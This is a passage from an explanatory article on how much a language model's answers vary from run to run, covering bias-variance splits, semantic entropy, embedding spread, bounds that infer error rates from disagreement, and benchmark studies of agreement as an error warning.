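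Now suppose that the first error makes every later part wrong in a fixed way, as when one misplaced class pushes all the others into the wrong hours. The final answer then depends only on where the first error occurs, so there are just 41 possible answers, and two runs match about 5% of the time. The most common answer comes from runs that go wrong at the first part. It appears in 10% of runs and the right answer in 1.5%, so more samples would only confirm a wrong answer.

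Real runs seem to be closer to the coin toss. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. They used more than 2,400 runs in which each step was labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference may come from the tasks rather than the errors, since a hard task makes every step more likely to go wrong. But when Rahman and colleagues had AI judges sort the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones, the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

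Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the toy model doesn't allow. After a first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, compared with 19% for computer-use agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a software agent can detect a mistake when a test fails. Recovery should reduce the scatter, since it brings runs that went wrong in different places back to a correct result.

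Agents often ignore feedback. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. The error that led to the failure typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The study included only failed runs, so we can't tell from these figures how often agents recover in general.

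### Splitting error into bias and variance

In the version of the toy model with a tempting mistake, most runs share one error and scatter because of the others. Statisticians call the steady lean towards a wrong result bias and the variation between runs variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured both in real models. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably, but their measurements also bear on why answers scatter. They start from a standard identity:

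$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

The variance share of error is the fraction that comes from inconsistency between runs. Hägele and colleagues call it error-incoherence, and calculate it over a set of questions $q_i$ as

$$\text{Variance share} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

The split is easiest to see in their programming tasks, which come from a benchmark called SWE-bench. A model has to fix a fault in a real program, and a set of automatic tests checks the result. If a model passes one test in a fraction $\bar{y}$ of its runs, the error on that test is $1-\bar{y}$, the squared bias is $(1-\bar{y})^2$ and the variance is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$. Four invented tests show what this means over thirty runs:

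| Runs that pass | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

A high variance share means that a model mostly fails tests it passes on other runs, rather than tests it rarely or never passes.

On multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models for the probability that each option was correct, which let them express doubt. Write $y$ for the correct answer, $f$ for the probabilities from one run and $\bar{f}$ for a kind of average over runs. The main version of the split is then

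$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(y, f)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \bar{f}) + \mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{f} \,\|\, f)]$$

The left side is the average error, which grows as a run gives less probability to the correct option. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right is the distance from the correct answer to the average run, and the second is the average distance from that average to each run. Two other ways of measuring error gave similar results.

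The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were GPQA, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as how a model would react to being disconnected. They took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each, so some of the measured variance comes from changes in the prompt.

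### Reasoning length, model size and averaging

The variance share rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions on SWE-bench, for all the models and tasks. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and found that errors were less consistent from run to run on questions that took longer reasoning. On open-ended safety questions, which have no single correct text, the answers also usually differed more in meaning as reasoning got longer.

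Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To control for difficulty, the team split each question's runs on GPQA and SWE-bench at the median length and calculated the variance share for each half. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their variance share was substantially higher, which means their answers disagreed more.

This doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter, because a model may write more when it is undecided. When the team used a setting to make the models reason longer, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may therefore be a sign of trouble, but telling a model to think longer doesn't seem to cause it.

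To compare model sizes, the team grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, a smaller share of their error also came from variance. On the hardest, that share stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. Larger models had reduced their bias more than their variance on those questions.

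Two further experiments suggested that larger or more intelligent systems have a higher variance share, but neither is strong evidence about current language models. In one, the team trained very small models, with at most 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. In the other, a survey of 15 people, some ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked the same list by coherence. The entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. In a summary that they have since revised, Hägele and colleagues describe the link between intelligence and the variance share as an "inconsistent relationship" and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

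Averaging several samples reduces variance. The team took 320 samples from o4-mini on each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of $E$ samples, for group sizes up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, as theory predicts, but bias stayed the same, so averaging doesn't help when all the error is bias. If the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, averaging nine samples cuts the variance to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.02.

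Averaging works on GPQA because every run assigns probabilities to the same four options. Twenty different timetables have no useful average, and in the toy model with forty parts, a vote among twenty answers usually ends in a tie. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps a model could complete. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

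### What the variance share leaves out

Critics objected to the word "incoherence". The measure compares only the outcomes of different runs, not the reasoning within each run, so it can't show that a model reasons incoherently. A model could reason carefully and consistently in each of ten runs but overlook a different rule each time. A poker player who deliberately varies their bets as part of a good strategy would also score as incoherent.

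The variance share is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model is wrong. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has a variance share of 99.9%, though it is rarely wrong. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a share of zero. Hägele and colleagues accept this because they set out to study what kinds of errors models make, not how many.

A rising variance share doesn't always mean more scattered answers either. Suppose we score only the final answer in the original toy model, using another error measure that Hägele and colleagues tried, the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct one. The variance share is 77% with five parts and 51% with forty, although the answers scatter far more with forty. With forty parts, the right answer is so rare that the average of all the runs is far from it, and that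 distance counts as bias. So a user who sees twenty different answers can't infer that the variance share is high.

Random mistakes don't necessarily raise the variance share, although some critics called the main finding obvious because models make more such mistakes on harder tasks. If we score each part of the toy model like a test in SWE-bench, the share is 90% with five parts or with forty. Making every part harder, so that the success rate falls to 80%, lowers the share to 80% too. The share can rise on long tasks only if more of the failures there are on things the model gets right on other runs. The rise is therefore a real finding about the models, though it doesn't show what causes the failures.

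Another criticism is that the measure merges different kinds of failure. A model may read an important fact early and lose track of it thousands of words later. It may never look for the fact, or it may take account of everything and still choose badly. One critic predicted that losing track is the main cause of inconsistency in long runs, and suggested testing this by repeating the fact just before the decision to see whether the error disappears. The critic offered no results.

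Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism, either experimentally or theoretically. They suggest that small variations accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them, which fits both the toy model and self-conditioning. They counted how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning, as a rough sign of self-correction, but found no clear relation to the variance share on GPQA. The closest thing to a direct test is the experiment in which Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's wrong answers with correct ones. They found that past errors reduce later accuracy, but didn't measure whether removing those errors also brings the final answers of different runs closer together.

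## How is disagreement measured, and what does it prove?

Calculating the variance share requires knowing the right answers, so a user who doesn't know them needs a measure that works on the model's answers alone. Several such measures exist, but they can rank the same two sets of answers in opposite orders. Under certain conditions, wide disagreement proves that the model is often wrong, whatever the right answer is.

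### Five measures on four sets of answers

This example returns to the school's question about weekly hours, using the three earlier sets of ten answers and a new set in which five runs give 14 and the others give 11, 12, 13, 15 and 16. For each set, $p_1$ is the share of runs that give the most frequent answer, $p_2$ is the share that give the second most frequent, and so on up to $p_K$, where $K$ is the number of different answers.

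| Measure | Formula | Nine and one | Five, four and one | Five and five singles | All different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | $p_1$ | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Gap between first and second | $p_1 - p_2$ | 80 points | 10 points | 40 points | 0 |
| Distinct answers | $K$ | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Chance that two runs differ | $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ | 18% | 58% | 70% | 90% |

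Entropy takes every answer into account. It is zero when all the runs agree and highest when they all differ. A set with entropy $H$ is as spread out as $e^H$ equally common answers, so the four sets correspond to about 1.4, 2.6, 4.5 and 10 answers. The last row gives the chance that two new runs would disagree if the shares were the model's true probabilities.

Agreement is 50% in both of the middle sets, but the other measures differ and rank the two sets in opposite orders. The set with five single answers has more distinct answers and higher entropy, yet its leading answer is 40 points ahead, compared with 10 in the five-to-four set. The gap is therefore the better guide to whether a repeat vote would give the same result, and entropy is the better guide to how widely the model's answers spread.

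*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the gap between the top answer's share of the runs and the runner-up's for cases like this. Its example compares two distributions over ten answers, both with the top answer at 50%. In the first, the runner-up has 49%, so the gap is one point. In the second, the other nine answers split the rest equally, so the gap is about 44 points.

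They also rescale entropy to a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more consistent:

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln K}$$

Because $K$ counts only the answers that appeared, the scale changes from set to set. The five-to-four set scores 0.14 and the set with five single answers scores 0.16, which reverses their ranking by plain entropy. An even split between two answers scores zero, the same as ten different answers. Lyu and colleagues found that the most useful of their three measures varied from model to model.

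All of these measures lose information when there are few samples. In the toy model with forty parts, the true entropy is about 13, but the value measured from twenty runs can't exceed $\ln 20$, which is about 3. Once every run gives a different answer, the count can't show whether the model is choosing among a hundred answers or a trillion.

### Grouping free text by meaning

Using the table requires being able to tell when two answers are the same. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that measuring disagreement in free text involves two separate tasks: comparing answers in pairs and combining the comparisons into one number. Researchers have worked mostly on the second task and borrowed tools for the first.

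The best-known method is semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) set out. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to look for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right form of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues did not aim to catch mistakes that a model makes every time.

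The method first draws ten answers at temperature 1, then groups them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" alone implies nothing about France, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." A second language model, GPT-3.5, judges whether one answer implies another. The program compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

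Next, the program adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the texts in each group, after adjusting for their length and rescaling the totals so that they sum to one. If $P(c \mid x)$ is the resulting probability of meaning $c$ for question $x$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

Many companies don't reveal the probabilities their models assign to answers. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group instead. It calculates entropy as in the table, but groups answers by meaning rather than by number. Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well as the version that uses probabilities. If three runs answer "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", entropy over the exact texts is 1.10, while entropy over meanings is zero because all three answers mean the same thing.

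The method can sort compatible answers into different groups. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one sampled answer gave the year 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method separated them. The entropy of those three answers is 0.64, when it should arguably be zero, depending on whether the person asking needs the exact day.

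Longer texts cause another difficulty, since two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they include. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. A model wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The researchers measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions.

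Splitting a text like this works better for separate facts than for interacting parts. In the toy model with forty parts, the entropy of each part is only 0.33, even though whole answers almost never match. Low entropy for every class in a timetable therefore doesn't mean the runs agree on the whole timetable. Measuring part by part can still help a reviewer see where the runs differ.

### The spread of embeddings

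Another approach avoids sorting altogether. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space, and texts with similar meanings should land close together. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, scale the points so that each lies at distance 1 from the origin, find their average $\bar{u}$, and measure how far the $N$ answers $u_i$ lie from it. They compare two formulas:

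$$\text{EigenEmbed} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert u_i - \bar{u} \rVert_2^2 \qquad\qquad \text{RDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert u_i - \bar{u} \rVert_1$$

EigenEmbed averages the squared straight-line distances. The radial dispersion score (RDS) adds up distances measured along the axes, like the blocks walked between two points on a street grid.

Suppose ten answers lie on a circle. If they all fall on one point, EigenEmbed and RDS are both zero. If five fall at $(1, 0)$ and five directly opposite, their average is the centre of the circle, EigenEmbed reaches its maximum of 1, and RDS is 10. If the ten are spaced evenly around the circle, EigenEmbed is still 1 but RDS rises to about 13, so only RDS distinguishes two opposed groups from complete scatter. Nguyen and colleagues count this extra sensitivity as the advantage of their score.

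But RDS also depends on the direction of the axes. Rotating the two opposed camps by 45 degrees raises RDS from 10 to about 14, although the answers disagree as much as before. This probably matters less with real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions.

A larger problem is that answers to the same question share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings can be similar even when the answers contradict each other. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact, for example from Paris to Madrid. A general-purpose embedding model gave these contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. If ten answers split evenly between two contradictory answers with that similarity, EigenEmbed is only 0.045, where 0 means complete agreement.

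Embeddings can hide real disagreement, while small models trained to judge implication tend to report disagreement that doesn't exist. Hoche and colleagues gave such implication models pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The average similarity was only 0.29. When the researchers trained an encoder to compare only the fact in question, existing measures predicted errors better in 120 of 126 settings, which suggests that the measures had been limited more by how answers were compared than by the formula.

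In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), several automatic methods agreed with a human rater on roughly 80% to 90% of answer pairs. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so at that rate a method would disagree with the rater on about five to nine of them.

Implication models do worse on code. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports that they can't reliably tell apart programs that behave differently. Two programs may differ in only one symbol, yet that symbol may change every result. A better way to compare programs is to run them and check whether their outputs match.

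### What scatter proves

Assume that a question has exactly one right answer and that we can always tell whether two answers are the same. Let $E$ be the chance that a sample is wrong. The right answer then has probability $1 - E$, which can't exceed the probability of the most likely answer:

$$1 - E \le p_1$$

If the model gives its most common answer half the time, we know that at least half of its samples are wrong, even if we don't know which answer is right.

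A similar argument works for pairs. Let $D$ be the chance that two independent samples differ. Both are right with probability $(1-E)^2$, and when both are right they must match. They can differ only in the remaining cases, so

$$D \le 1 - (1-E)^2 = E(2-E) \le 2E$$

The looser bound, $2E$, holds because at least one sample is wrong whenever two differ, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong. Unlike the tighter bound, this doesn't require the samples to be independent.

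Solving the tighter bound for the error gives

$$E \ge 1 - \sqrt{1-D}$$

If the shares in the four sets were the model's true probabilities, the bound on pairs would prove error rates of at least 9%, 35%, 45% and 68%. The share of the most common answer would prove higher minimums of 10%, 50%, 50% and 90%. The bound on pairs is still useful because it needs only two samples at a time, not a complete list of answers and their probabilities.

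Ten runs give only an estimate of those probabilities, so the proof must allow for chance. If the model were right at least 40% of the time, the right answer would usually appear at least twice in ten runs, and the chance of getting ten different answers would be below 5%. Ten different answers therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the model is right less than about 40% of the time. With twenty different answers, the limit falls to about 22%.

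Agreement among the samples does not prove that they are correct. If all the samples match, $D$ is zero and the bound shows only that the error is at least zero. The samples would match whether the model was always right or always made the same mistake.

Even when runs often disagree, the true error rate can be far above the proven minimum. In the version of the toy model with five parts and one tempting mistake, two runs differ about 74% of the time. That proves an error rate of at least 49%, but the actual rate is 80%. The bound is weak here because it allows for the possibility that wrong answers never match, and in this model wrong answers often match.

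Scatter doesn't prove the most common answer wrong either. In the original toy model with forty parts, the right answer would usually win a vote among 500 runs, even though over 98% of them are wrong. The bound applies to a typical sample, not to the most common answer. In the set with five single answers, at least half the runs are wrong, but 14 may still be the right number of hours.

### A test on programs

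Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, proved the looser bound for programs. They define a model's error on a task as the chance that a program it writes gives the wrong output on a randomly chosen input. Disagreement, which they call incoherence, is the chance that two of its programs give different outputs on such an input. When the outputs differ, at least one is wrong, so the disagreement can't exceed twice the error.

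The researchers tested 16 models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP (426 tasks) and HumanEval (164 tasks). Each model wrote ten programs per task at temperature 0.6. The researchers ran the programs on 1,000 inputs, made by altering the benchmarks' own test inputs. For each input, they picked two of the ten programs at random and compared their outputs. They also compared programs with a reference solution to find out which tasks had programs that were actually wrong.

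Disagreement revealed 69% of the faulty tasks on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval, averaged over the models. There were no false alarms, as the proof guarantees. A task counted as faulty if the tests found even one wrong output, so these figures are shares of the tasks on which a model sometimes errs, not shares of the wrong programs. Disagreement doesn't show which of two programs is wrong.

The remaining third of faulty tasks produced no visible disagreement. On tasks where the programs' outputs always matched, the average error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks.

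Detection also varied widely between models. On HumanEval, disagreement revealed 92% of the faulty tasks for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but only 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because disagreement revealed 75% of the faulty tasks for DeepSeek-Coder R1, whose average error of 7% was close to Claude's 6%. Claude's mistakes apparently tended to repeat from run to run.

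Disagreement worked better for comparing models than for checking individual tasks. Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models by how many tasks showed any disagreement, then by how many showed any error. The two rankings were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. A benchmark might therefore rank models without reference solutions, although a model that repeats its mistakes would rank too high.

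More programs per task revealed more faults. The team varied the number for GPT-4o:

| Programs per task | Faulty tasks revealed, MBPP | Faulty tasks revealed, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Going from 10 programs to 50 increased detection by at least eight percentage points on each benchmark, but raised the cost of the MBPP run from about $9 to $44. One extra program revealed a third or more of the faulty tasks. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to about 80%. However, a warning at temperature 1 applies to programs written at that temperature, and the model might make the same mistake less often, or never, at a lower setting.

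### How many matching samples are enough?

A user who sees no disagreement may simply have looked too little. If two programs differ with probability $\varepsilon$, then $n$ independent comparisons will all match with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To keep that probability at or below $\delta$, Valentin and colleagues show that it is enough to make

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

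comparisons, where the brackets mean rounding up. To rule out disagreement above 10% with 95% confidence, set $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The fraction is 28.4, so 29 matching comparisons are enough. Ruling out disagreement above 1% takes 299.

Each comparison needs two new programs and a new input, so 29 comparisons use 58 programs. Running the same ten programs on 1,000 inputs doesn't meet this condition. It tests those ten thoroughly but doesn't show how an eleventh would behave.

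*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) uses the formula more efficiently by counting programs instead of pairs. If 29 programs all behave alike on the test inputs, the chance that the next one will behave differently is at most 10%, with 95% confidence. With only ten matching programs, that upper limit rises to about 26%.

For a question with one final answer, disagreement below 10% means that the model gives the same answer at least 90% of the time. Its error rate is therefore at most 10% if that answer is right and at least 90% if it is wrong. The 29 comparisons rule out error rates between those two figures, but no number of further comparisons can show whether the answer is right.

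### When the guarantee lapses

Everything so far applies only to questions with one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) includes questions with more than one, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." If a model knows both factions and picks either with equal chance, two runs will give different answers half the time, though neither is ever wrong. With $N$ equally likely valid answers, two runs differ with probability $1 - 1/N$, which is 80% for five answers.

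Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 ways of scoring a model's uncertainty, and all became less useful on such questions. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and the score for counting distinct meanings fell from 0.45 to 0.30.

Problems with interacting parts often have several valid answers. For example, many timetables may achieve the smallest number of weekly hours, so two runs of the model that place biology at different hours may both be right. A school can avoid counting these as disagreement by comparing only the number of hours, or by checking each timetable against the rules and ignoring harmless differences.

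Some programming tasks also allow several correct answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) discusses a task where a program fills the gaps in one string so that it contains the letters of another in order. Given "a?a" and "ab", the program must return "aba", but many other inputs have more than one correct result.

Voting can then fail even when most runs are right. Suppose 60% of runs are right but spread evenly over six valid answers, while the other 40% share one mistake. The mistake wins the vote with 40%, against 10% for each valid answer. Both bounds also fail. The model is right in 60% of runs, but its most common answer appears in only 40%. Two runs differ 78% of the time, which exceeds the 64% limit for an error rate of 40%.

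A model's answers can disagree because the question is ambiguous. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicate occurrences from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one program keeps only the numbers that appear once and returns 1, 3, 5. Another drops the repeats and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Both are defensible, so the disagreement shows that the request was unclear and doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. The useful response is to ask what the user meant.

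Ambiguous questions also don't always produce disagreement. Goloburda and colleagues removed essential details from questions and found that models almost never asked for clarification. The models often settled on one interpretation and answered consistently. Richter and Papadakis describe an MBPP task in which a program has to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number.

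This also limits what we can conclude from the absence of false alarms in Valentin and colleagues' experiments. The benchmark accepts only the reference solution's output for each input, so when two programs differ, it marks at least one as wrong, even if both follow a sensible reading of the task. In ordinary use, there is no reference solution to determine which reading is correct, and some warnings will result from ambiguous wording in the request.

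Finally, the guarantee lapses if equal answers count as different. Suppose a comparison wrongly separates two right answers with probability $f$. Even a model that never errs will then appear to disagree with itself at that rate, and the minimum error becomes

$$E \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-D}{1-f}}$$

whenever $D$ is greater than $f$. If two runs appear to differ 58% of the time and $f$ is 20%, the proven error falls from 35% to about 28%. If they appear to differ only 18% of the time, the disagreement proves nothing.

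Treating different answers as equal harms the proof less than treating equal answers as different. It lowers the measured disagreement, so the user gets fewer warnings, but each warning is still valid as long as the question has one right answer. Comparing programs by running them on a limited set of inputs can cause only this kind of mistake, because it can miss differences on untested inputs but any difference it finds is real.

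## How well does disagreement predict errors in tests?

Wide disagreement means that many of a model's samples are wrong, but a user who takes a vote needs to know whether the winning answer is wrong. Researchers can check this only on questions with known answers. In these tests, the level of agreement predicts errors fairly well on short, easy tasks and poorly on hard multiple-choice science questions. Many errors also occur with little or no disagreement.

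### A test with 265,000 answers

In one experiment, 53 members of a graduate course tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that doesn't write out long reasoning by default. They used hard questions from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions. Each person collected about 100 sets of 50 samples, and several people tested the same questions.

Althoubi reports rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between how much the answers agreed and whether the most common answer was correct, where 0 would mean no relation. Even a perfect warning would usually have a correlation below 1, because agreement takes many values while an answer is either right or wrong. If half the answers were right, the highest possible correlation would be about 0.87. Agreement therefore gave some information about correctness in every comparison but was far from a reliable guide.

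Agreement was most misleading for the largest model, GPT-4.1. It reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of its GPQA sets, and the plurality answer was wrong in 48% of those. In one comparison, its samples agreed more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but it was right less often (33% versus 40%).

Some of this agreement came from an option's position rather than its content. In a separate check, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 answered each of 48 GPQA questions 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. After shuffling, the accuracy of the plurality answer fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. With so few questions, chance could explain part of these drops. But GPT-4.1 mini kept the same plurality answer in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models also tended to avoid option D,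 whatever it contained.

The 48% figure calls for some caution because the participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which version of a model answered or when. Some GPQA questions also seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong official answer, so a few of the answers marked wrong may have been correct.

### What a warning catches and what it misses

A correlation covers all levels of agreement, but a warning depends on the cases where agreement is low. Two rates measure how well a warning works: the hit rate, which is the share of wrong plurality answers it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right ones it flags. If a warning went off at random, the two rates would be equal.

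In a smaller follow-up to the course experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 GPQA questions ten times each. Its most common answer was right on 28 questions and wrong on 20. Agreement was at least 80% on 42 questions, and 15 of those answers were wrong. Opus got five of the other six wrong. A warning triggered by agreement below 80% would therefore have been correct five times out of six, but would have missed 15 of the 20 errors.

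Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on easier tasks: 50 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 30 short writing tasks with a rule, such as writing about the weather without using digits. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving 520 sets of five answers. All five answers matched in 421 sets, and the shared answer was wrong in 40 of them. In the other 99 sets, the most common answer was wrong in 61.

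*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, with 64 samples per question. When agreement was below half, the plurality answer was right 34% of the time for Qwen and 30% for Llama, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Models and task | Warn when | Flagged answers that were wrong | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
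|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA | agreement is below 80% | 5 of 6 | 25% | 4% |
| Four models, short tasks | any of five samples differs | 61 of 99 | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | agreement is below 50% | 37 of 56 | 30% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA | agreement is below 50% | 55 of 79 | 40% | 39% |

For the two small models, the warning did little better than chance. About 70% of Llama's flagged answers were wrong, compared with 69% of all its answers. Raising the cutoff to 75% wouldn't help. The warning would then catch 78% of Qwen's errors but also flag 58% of its right answers. For Llama, it would flag right answers slightly more often than wrong ones.

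The value of a warning also depends on how often the model errs. In Arana and colleagues' test, about 19% of all plurality answers were wrong, compared with 62% of the flagged ones. If the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only a quarter of the warnings would be correct for a model that was wrong 5% of the time, and 87% would be correct for a model that was wrong half the time.

The 60% hit rate is also somewhat inflated. For the writing tasks, Arana and colleagues recorded only whether each output obeyed the rule, then measured disagreement among those results. The samples disagreed only if some passed this correctness check and others failed it, and a user who can run the check doesn't need the warning. These tasks supplied 30 of the 101 errors, and the published scores imply that the warning caught at least 28 of those 30. It therefore caught at most 33 (46%) of the other 71.

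Althoubi looked at questions on which only one to three of eight samples were right. The most common answer was correct on about 10% of these for models that reasoned in writing, and 14% for the others. With so few right samples, the right answer can be the most common only if the wrong samples are split among enough different answers, which rarely happened on these benchmarks.

### When voting lowers accuracy

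A vote can do worse than a single sample when one wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote among 64 samples is right less than 10% of the time.

Bahuguna compared a single sample with a 64-sample vote on each question. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because some of the gains on other questions were very large. Many of the harmed questions were ones the model usually got wrong anyway. Qwen's most common answer was wrong on 125 of the 198 questions, and on nearly all of these an occasional sample was right, so voting removed a small chance of success.

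Agreement might at least show when a few samples are enough. Bahuguna tried a gate that drew eight samples, accepted the most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed on it, and otherwise took a vote among 64. The gate used about a third fewer samples than always using 64, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points. None of the 22 settings he tried was meaningfully more accurate. This is a weaker test of disagreement as a warning than the hit and false-alarm rates, because the gate responded to low agreement only by voting again.

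### Answer format

Multiple-choice questions are a hard test for agreement because there are few wrong answers to choose from. Althoubi compared formats on eight models with at most 32 billion parameters, using eight samples per question. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a right answer has more agreement than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For Qwen3 on MATH-500, a set of open-ended maths problems, AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96. Across all eight models, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and from 0.61 to 0.80 on GPQA, which has four.

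Part of the gap comes from lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. If its overall accuracy is $a$, then

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

A signal can at best separate known answers from wrong ones. It can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the AUROC can't exceed

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

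Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA questions that it answered with a valid option. By this formula, it could answer only about 18% of them without guessing, and no signal could score above 0.735. Agreement scored 0.605.

Guessing explains only part of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B with reasoning scored 0.77 on GPQA but could have reached 0.93, and every model could have reached at least 0.98 on MMLU-Pro. Models also repeat some mistakes from one sample to the next.

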